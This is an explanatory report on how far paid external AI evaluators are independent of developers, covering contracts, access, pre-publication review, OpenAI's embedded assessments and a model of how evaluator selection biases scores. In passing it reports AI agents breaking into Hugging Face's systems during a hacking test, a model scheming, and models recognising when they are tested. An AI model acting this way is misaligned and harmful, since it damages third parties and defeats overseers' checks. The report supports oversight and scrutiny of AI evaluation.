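# Independence of external AI auditors paid by the developers they evaluate

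## What independence means and who pays AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's models or reviews its safety practices. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have let such organisations test their models since 2023. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or working with pathogens, and for unintended behaviour, such as deception. Their results can influence whether and how a company releases a model. The public learns the results from the "system card", a report the developer issues with a new model, or from the evaluators' own reports.

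AI evaluators mostly work at the developer's invitation. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that no law compelled developers to admit them as of autumn 2026. The developer therefore usually picks the evaluator, negotiates the terms and offers to pay. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors in much the same way, and the parties to an arbitration (a private hearing that takes the place of a court case) often choose and pay their arbitrators. Both professions have detailed rules for these arrangements, while AI evaluation has little more than a voluntary standard that several organisations have adopted.

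### First, second and third parties

In a first-party evaluation, the developer examines its own model, while in a third-party evaluation, the examiner has no stake in the developer. In product certification, the "second party" is usually the customer, who inspects the goods before buying them, but writers on AI audits tend to use the term for a contractor the developer hires.

AI companies use "third party" more loosely, for any outside body. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments by their purpose, which is to confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. The definition does not depend on who pays, so much of what OpenAI calls third-party work would count as second-party work under the stricter usage. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by sorting auditors into the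 developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of the developer, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors and academics. The second group combines selection and payment, although a developer can select an evaluator without paying it, or pay one that somebody else selected.

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because people who evaluate their own organisation may be more forgiving than outsiders. Insiders do have better access to the system and, at least in 2024, had more mature methods, as the report acknowledges. NTIA also treats independence as the foundation of auditing in other fields. In the strict sense, an audit ends in an opinion on whether claims or practices meet a stated standard. AI has few agreed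 standards, so much of what people call auditing is evaluation in a broader sense.

Accountants' codes of ethics distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor has *independence of mind* when ties to the client do not sway the auditor's judgement, and *independence in appearance* when an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that they do. Outsiders cannot observe a state of mind, so most rules regulate the circumstances that would make a reasonable person doubt the auditor's independence.

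A *conflict of interest* is a tie or an interest that could bias the evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does in a given case. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list several that apply to AI assessors. A small organisation may depend on fees from the companies it examines, or on regular contracts from one of them. Its staff may hold shares in a developer, which is quite likely if they used to work there and cannot yet sell them. They may also hope to work there later.

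Personal ties can also affect an evaluator's independence. According to NPR, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These ties may not have affected METR's judgement, but a reader of its reports would still want to know about them. Such ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

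### The stages of an engagement

An engagement is one agreed piece of evaluation work. It runs through six stages: approach, negotiation, contract, work, report and renewal.

The *approach* is the first contact about a possible job. Often a developer with a model close to release writes to an evaluator it knows. Evaluators can also start the process, as METR did when it proposed how developers could work with it in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Developers have few evaluators to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

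In the *negotiation*, the two sides discuss what the evaluator will examine, with what access, for how long, for what fee, and what it may publish. All communication before they agree on terms is pre-engagement contact. The developer has more bargaining power because it can choose another evaluator or skip the evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms". Evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research.

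The contract sets out what the developer and the evaluator have agreed, but outsiders seldom see it. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements, and one excerpt classifies the agreement's terms as confidential information.

The *work* can take quite different forms, and OpenAI distinguishes three:

- In an independent evaluation, outside teams apply their own methods to a model and reach their own conclusion about some capability. For GPT-5 these covered, among other things, offensive hacking and "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not set.
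- In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's methods and evidence without repeating its experiments. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had trained the model to behave as dangerously as possible, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve, and it invited assessors to criticise the procedure. It then recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest.
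- In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score its usefulness in a survey.

An evaluator can exercise the most judgement when it designs the tests. In a methodology review, the developer has already chosen the experiments, and in a survey, the developer has usually chosen the questions. Terms can also change after the work begins. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the model Astra but received four.

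At the *report* stage, the evaluator writes up its findings and the developer checks the draft. OpenAI reviews and approves publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The next stage is *renewal*, when the developer decides whether to invite the same evaluator again. Repeat work is common. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. Of those twelve, nine covered OpenAI models and five covered Anthropic models (two covered both). The other three had no company involvement and all concerned the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Besides these, METR's *Updates* record five reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

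Developers and evaluators sometimes discuss the next job before the first has started. When OpenAI signed agreements with Transluce and three other assessors in November 2026, OpenAI and Transluce already intended a follow-on of about eight weeks, as the newsletter writer thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A developer has read an evaluator's first report by the time it approaches the evaluator again, so the report can affect whether the evaluator is rehired.

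### Four ways of paying

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, which can be direct payment or subsidized use of its models, for instance through API credits. Some assessors decline because of their views on such payment. OpenAI argues that the field needs stable funding, and states that no payment ever depends on the results.

Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI scheming, generally asks its clients to pay fair market value, following the model of larger and older industries. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes this as an arrangement to use until other mechanisms become promising. Under the same policy, Apollo refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome. Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone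 with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation.

OpenAI and Apollo thus agree on contingent fees. A ban on them is the easiest rule to accept, but it only stops an evaluator's payment from depending on what it finds. An evaluator that hopes for another contract next year could still lose it by writing a harsh report.

METR accepts no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations. It also refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models). In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Tokens are the units of text that companies use to measure and bill model use. OpenAI counts credits for model use as a form of compensation,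 while METR describes itself as uncompensated and discloses the tokens separately. Whether an evaluator "takes money" can therefore depend on which convention is used.

Donations also raise the question of where the donors' wealth comes from. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that many nonprofit evaluators belong to a small network of shared funders, board members and former AI company staff. He cites the head of Guidelight, another organisation in the field, who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. His sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), adds that the evaluators' voluntary standard, AEF-1, allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

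That second post is a polemic written on the assumption that the evaluators are captured. But it is right that an evaluator can refuse money from every developer and still depend on people who profit when developers do well.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, run on public money. Some private evaluators also receive state funds. METR lists the British institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Stein and colleagues recommend that regulators fund both state institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public budgets and industry fees. Developers would still bear part of the cost, but if the state set and collected the fee, a single developer could not withhold its share after a bad report.

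### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Public alarm followed, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer and have access to its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) later compared that phrase with the company's actual plans.

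Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting firm Accenture. The two firms already had a separate business relationship to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies, and their press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest, NPR found.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, responded to the pledges on 18 September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than a hundred people signed. Under its terms, no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no reward should depend on the findings. Accenture's position seems hard to reconcile with the condition on other commercial business. The signatories also want evaluators to be funded in a way that makes them confident of continued support after unflattering results.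 They do not ask evaluators to refuse ordinary fees from the companies they examine.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing.

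The pledges and the accord created an expectation of outside scrutiny but left its terms to the companies. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it remained unclear how evaluators should be funded, how much access they should get and how they should report. The board committee partly settles whom auditors report to, but the four layers do not resolve whether an auditor may take a serious finding past the board to a government or the public.

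### Three separate threats

A developer can influence an evaluation in three ways: payment, selection and early contact. Debate about evaluators tends to focus on payment.

Payment gives the evaluator something to lose, but the developer's choice of evaluator can bias results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten honest evaluators differ in how strictly they read ambiguous evidence, and a developer who knows their past work hires the most lenient. That evaluator reports what it believes, yet the public still gets a more favourable report than a random choice would have produced on average. Developers can also select the individuals who do the work. In many cases under the November agreements, OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

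In early conversations, before they agree on terms, a developer can describe the result it expects, and an evaluator eager for the job can hint at what it is likely to find. This could happen even if a regulator assigned the evaluator and the state paid it.

Avoiding one threat to independence therefore does not protect an evaluator from the others. METR takes no fees, but developers decide whether to invite it, and it acknowledges that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Apollo takes fees and has rules against side payments, but those rules do not cover how developers choose their evaluators. A state institute does not depend on clients, but it needs the developer's consent unless the law gives it a right of access. If a regulator picked the auditor and the developer paid it, the developer would not control the selection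 but could still influence the auditor through the fee.

The threats to independence also arise at different stages. Early contact matters during the initial approach and the negotiation, and selection matters at the initial approach and again at renewal. Payment matters from the fee negotiation until the evaluator learns whether it will be hired again. For each threat, the questions are how much it changes what evaluators find and publish, and whether a rule that applies at one stage can still have any effect at the next.

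## What developers and evaluators settle before the work begins

An evaluator can report only on what its contract lets it examine and publish. A developer has legitimate reasons to negotiate each term, but any term can make a finding narrower than readers realise, even if nobody tries to sway the evaluator's judgement.

Much of what the public knows about such terms concerns OpenAI, which published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025 and announced four new agreements a year later.

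### The question

A developer about to release a model needs advice that is relevant to the release and quick to follow. OpenAI limited the scope accordingly when it invited outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss in 2025. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope if it concerned catastrophic risk, if it would add tests or improve the methods for drawing out the model's dangerous abilities, and if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of the review guidelines had also covered measures to reduce the risk.

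METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of the 17. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability, OpenAI's label for one level of dangerous ability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

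The scope left out several questions that the public would probably ask first. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model's weights. It reviewed whether the criteria for High capability were clear, but OpenAI had not asked it whether they were valid. OpenAI also had not asked about anyone with more resources than the attacker it had assumed, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on. Somebody who hears that METR reviewed gpt-oss, and that OpenAI followed most of its urgent advice, could easily conclude that METR thought the release was safe, but METR took no position on that. METR listed these limits in its own post, so a careful reader can avoid the mistake.

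The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, were much more ambitious. The partners were Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. All four were to look at some aspect of alignment, which means whether a model does what its developers intend. The table shows what OpenAI and its partners disclosed about the plans.

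| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run; scope of a second assessment not agreed |
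| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Work meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo largely got to study the question it wanted. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October, had named four claims that any developer should be able to make: training did not reward a model for subverting its developers' controls, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models never attempted it while the company used them internally, and the models' reasoning would reveal any attempt. The four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)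 match these claims.

METR got much less than it had asked for. In October it proposed a broad survey of misalignment to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR wrote that its experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's when studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, this included training code and the company's simulation tools. Thezvi reported that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

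METR and OpenAI agreed on a first phase that covers a single run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two had also agreed in principle on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but had not settled its scope.

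OpenAI's largest run is a sensible place to look for problems, and METR's freedom within it is valuable. But if METR finds little there, that result will not apply to other runs or to how OpenAI's staff use its agents day to day. Readers will need to know about the October proposal to see how much METR left unexamined and why.

The choice of questions can also leave a subject that no engagement covers. Thezvi points out that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's main job. Three examine models or tests. In his view, Goodfire's work looks much like ordinary contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire. Such work may well make the models safer, but it is harder to see as a check on OpenAI.

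### Access to models and documents

Developers have reason to restrict access, because a stolen model or training method could be very valuable to a rival and an unreleased model may be dangerous if misused. By default, OpenAI therefore offers assessors models that are ready or intended for public release, and it provides deeper access when a safety question requires it.

The kind of access affects what an evaluator can find. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester learns that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model knows the answer. OpenAI has therefore given biology and hacking testers some models with fewer safeguards. It has also let several organisations read the "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it answers, because it can reveal that a model is doing badly on purpose when the answers alone may not.

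The stage of development at which the evaluator sees a model also matters. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. A company may also use a model internally long before release, and some of the most severe risks may arise then. Apollo concluded that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

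Seven weeks later it settled for less. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, still lists substantial access: code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models that can be queried. OpenAI may withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible or poses a security risk, or to protect intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

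That last promise is hard for an outsider to check. Much of what would embarrass an AI developer is probably also commercially sensitive, so a company could usually cite intellectual property in good faith. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a partial remedy. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment. OpenAI decides each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions.

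Critics compared the assessors' access with the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio reported that she asked people to imagine an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

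Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, distinguished between giving auditors an employee's access and hiring them "to do a specific job". This seems to me the strongest part of the critics' case, because an evaluator with a fixed question and a selection of documents is less likely than an employee to come across problems that nobody thought to ask about.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that this access lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

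Starting small has some merit. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and far more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones, which reported this, belongs to an organisation that is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Wider access would not have helped them much without more time and people. thezvi thinks OpenAI has broken its promise, but still welcomed the pilots as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners.

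Still, the lack of a common standard does not explain the gap very well. METR and Apollo had both published detailed proposals in the weeks before the announcement, and Altman made his promise without waiting for a standard.

### The evaluator's team and the developer's staff

When OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to do this before letting strangers into its offices. The conflict check can also protect the evaluation, for instance by excluding someone with a stake in a rival.

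A developer could turn away the most sceptical researchers, or the evaluator might not propose them at all. Transluce's three grounds for rejecting a researcher do not include scepticism, but "conflict of interest" can be interpreted broadly. Evaluators could reduce this risk by publishing how many people a developer rejected and the grounds it gave, much as Transluce plans to do with requests for access.

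OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If any other employee approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that these interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

Apollo must also follow a rule on *attestation*, or formal confirmation by the company. If an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo may publish this only after OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

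The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. The evaluator's other option is to establish the fact for itself, but that depends on records that OpenAI may also withhold. In the worst case, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's side of it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked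 intellectual property, and he denied having done so.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

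OpenAI says all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement on 9 October, it referred to a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' published letter had not mentioned, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

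Nobody outside the company can settle this dispute from the public record. The three researchers and OpenAI all have reputations to protect. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for its silence, as thezvi allows, although he distrusts the company's explanation. But the episode could affect evaluations whichever side is right, because employees who do not know what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe and may avoid talking to METR at all.

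In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, and its November rules on approved contacts and attestation are clearer. Employees on the list now know that they may talk. But the company also knows who they are, and someone with something awkward to report may not want to be on the list.

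### Confidentiality and approval before publication

An evaluator that works for several developers will learn secrets from all of them, so each developer needs some protection. Developers also have a good reason to see a draft before it is published, because the evaluator may have misunderstood something or included instructions that would help a criminal. The excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 go well beyond these needs, at least as written.

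In those excerpts, the evaluator is the "Supplier" and its findings are "Supplier Work Product". The Supplier may use its findings for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the Supplier submits the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure.

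Read literally, the clause would let OpenAI block an accurate report that contained no secrets, because it does not limit this review to confidentiality and factual accuracy, the purposes OpenAI gives for it. It also lists no grounds for refusal, sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal. OpenAI described the excerpts as illustrative, so the full agreements may contain further protections.

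The definition of confidential information includes the Supplier Work Product, so the evaluator must keep its own findings confidential. It also includes the outputs of any "Non-Public Model", a model that OpenAI has not released by the date on which the evaluator proposes to publish. If OpenAI withheld a model because an evaluator found it too dangerous, that finding would stay confidential unless OpenAI permitted its publication. The public would then learn less about this model than about a safer one that was released, even if OpenAI kept using the dangerous model internally.

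Another excerpt has milder terms and appears to come from a different agreement, because it calls the parties by different names. Information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret, and a researcher may include results from a publicly available version of the technology in non-commercial publications without written approval. The agreement also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, as long as the researcher tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts has an exception for an evaluator who wants to warn a government on its own initiative.

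OpenAI has approved reports that were not especially flattering. Among those published after review, it names METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on the model o1, which found that o1 used scheming as a strategy. METR states that it did not change its conclusions in either its GPT-5 report or its gpt-oss post after the review. This is evidence that OpenAI does not routinely suppress bad news, though any report it had blocked would be missing from the record.

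METR made one material change to the gpt-oss post. The original version compared the published paper with an earlier draft when discussing OpenAI's response to the request for clear thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential. METR complied and disclosed the removal in a footnote. The conclusion stayed the same, but readers lost some of the evidence on the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully carried out.

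### Editorial control

The agreements of November 2026 improve on the 2025 excerpts, under which the evaluator could not reveal even the terms of its agreement without permission. Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can read the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may then state publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove something simply because it is unfavourable.

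But a redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion and leave only the conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, and a developer can more easily dispute the finding. Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction resembles the earlier clause on non-public models and covers models the company may already be using.

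Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the committee. The committee is supposed to be independent of management, so appealing to it is more than a formality. But it is still part of the organisation under examination, and the agreement as Transluce describes it has no outside arbiter.

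Anthropic's Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company. OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. A columnist in Financial Express accuses both companies of wanting independent scrutiny only as long as they decide what the public gets to know.

The columnist ignores the difference between the companies' positions and does not examine their contracts, so the accusation is too sweeping. But the columnist usefully distinguishes editorial control, which is the power to block or reword a conclusion the company dislikes, from correcting factual errors or withholding instructions for an attack. The columnist proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the published version always include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and a note of any serious disagreement.

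On this test the two companies' slogans are almost identical, and Transluce's agreement shows how little one can infer from them about a contract's terms. Transluce has "editorial control" even though OpenAI can request redactions and rule out the publication of results on some models. An Anthropic contract that promised publication without editorial control could contain the same restrictions. A proper comparison of the companies requires knowing who decides, under each contract, whether a disputed passage is confidential. Amodei's phrase "key findings" does not specify this, since it does not mention the evidence behind the findings.

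### Declining to give a result

An evaluator that concludes it cannot support a finding may withdraw, or finish the work and decline to give an opinion. The developer can fairly expect it to keep the secrets it has learned, since otherwise any evaluator could escape the confidentiality clause by resigning. Under terms like those of 2025, however, the evaluator would also need permission to explain which term it had objected to, so the public might learn only that no report had appeared.

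Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists its assessments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with a short summary of each. In the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026, Apollo writes, "We declined to provide any formal assessment", and gives no reason.

An evaluator might decline because it had too little time or access, or because it did not trust its own tests. Apollo had some reason to distrust its tests. In September 2025 it had reported strong "evaluation awareness" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that the model often recognised when it was being tested, and such a model may behave well only during tests. But Apollo still published an assessment of Sonnet 4.5, so evaluation awareness does not necessarily explain the later decision.

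Apollo deserves credit for putting the refusal on record instead of offering a weak reassurance. Still, readers cannot infer from a bare refusal either that Opus 4.6 was dangerous or that Anthropic had been uncooperative, and those two possibilities would call for quite different responses.

The November agreement with OpenAI gives Apollo what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo used these rights within three weeks. By early December, it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale agreed that Apollo might not reach a definitive finding.

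Apollo and OpenAI described the change differently. The Arabic-language outlet Elbadil, in *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had restricted the assessment to one part of the training of a single model. An OpenAI technical employee known as Roon answered that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model. Both descriptions could be accurate. A full training run provides a great deal of material, but Apollo had also set out to examine internal use, and it cannot test claims about that with training records alone. OpenAI still decided what Apollo would see, although Apollo could make the disagreement public.

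## How early contact can bias an evaluation

Conversations between a developer and an evaluator before they sign a contract can influence the evaluator's conclusions even if the contract is fair. The best evidence on how this happens comes from court experts, company auditors and credit rating agencies, whom researchers have studied for much longer than AI evaluators.

### Four mechanisms

A developer can use early talks to learn which evaluator is likely to be the most lenient, and then hire that one. To detect this, a researcher would need to know which evaluators the developer approached and rejected, and how those evaluators would have judged the same model.

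The first account an evaluator hears can also bias the evaluation. A developer might sincerely explain that a faulty tool caused an alarming result in an earlier test, and the evaluator might then dismiss similar results as faults too. A researcher could test for this by giving two groups of evaluators the same material, with one group reading the developer's account before the test records and the other reading it afterwards. If their final scores differed, the order must have mattered, because both groups would have read the same material.

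*Commitment* arises from what the evaluator tells the developer. An evaluator eager for the job may say that the model looks fairly safe, then find it awkward to write the opposite two months later. A researcher could test this by asking some evaluators to tell the developer what they expect to find and others to write their forecasts down privately. If commitment matters, those who told the developer will stick more closely to their forecasts when the evidence is unfavorable to the model.

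Friendly conversations can also create goodwill toward the developer, or a sense of being on its side. Researchers who study courts call the tendency of experts to reach conclusions that support the party that hired them *adversarial allegiance*. A researcher could isolate this effect by randomly assigning evaluators to different clients, such as a developer and a regulator, and giving them all the same briefing, fee and prospects of further work.

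A single remark can trigger more than one of these mechanisms. An evaluator that says the model looks safe has committed itself to that view and given the developer a reason to hire that evaluator. The mechanisms need different remedies, because random assignment by a regulator would only stop developers from choosing favorable evaluators.

### Selection among honest evaluators

A simple model shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose that evaluators score an AI system's risk, with higher scores meaning more danger. Their standards are honest but different, so some tend to score a little above the average evaluator and others a little below. An evaluator's leaning is the difference between their typical score and the average evaluator's, and σ is the standard deviation of these leanings.

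The developer talks to k evaluators and forms an impression of the score each would give. Let ρ be the correlation between these impressions and the final scores, ranging from 0 if the talks don't help predict the scores to 1 if they predict them perfectly. The developer hires the evaluator it expects to give the lowest score.

The size of the bias follows in two steps. The lowest of k impressions lies some distance below the average impression. Measured in standard deviations, this distance is on average the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. An impression one standard deviation below average predicts a final score that is ρσ points below average. The expected bias is therefore

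ρ × σ × (expected maximum of k standard normal draws).

With σ = 10, ρ = 0.6 and k = 4, this comes to about 6 points. A model with a true risk score of 50 would receive about 44 on average, which is low enough to pass if the limit is 45. This can happen without anyone lying, and every evaluator would have defended its score in good faith.

Scores vary around the average, and the evaluator the developer hires may still be strict. The chance that an evaluator would score this model below 45 is about 31% if the evaluator is picked at random and about 55% if the developer chooses.

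The table shows the expected bias in points for σ = 10.

| Evaluators approached | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 15.4 |

A developer can bias an evaluation by approaching only a few evaluators. With ρ = 0.6, approaching a second evaluator adds 3.4 points of bias, while approaching a fourth adds about 1.1. This matters in AI because a developer may have only a handful of candidates for any one kind of test.

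The model assumes that leanings are independent and normally distributed, that the average evaluator is right, that the developer cares only about the score, and that the evaluator does not change its standard after getting the job. Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic, including independence. Evaluators who share methods will also share some leanings, which a developer cannot avoid by choosing among them. If half of the variance in leanings is shared by all candidates, the developer can select only on the other half, so the relevant σ falls from 10 to about 7. The bias in the example then falls to about 4.4 points, provided the talks predict the remaining differences equally well.

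Developers also choose evaluators for competence, speed and reputation, and each of these criteria leaves less room to select for leniency. A developer that wanted to find every problem before release might choose the strictest evaluator, which would produce a bias of the same size in the other direction. Clearer standards would also reduce the bias, because they would reduce σ.

This effect is closely related to what decision analysts call the "optimizer's curse," in which whoever picks the option with the best estimate tends to pick one whose value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* that the expected overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. This reduction doesn't apply when a developer shops for an evaluator, because all the candidates would be scoring the same model and the true values are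 therefore identical.

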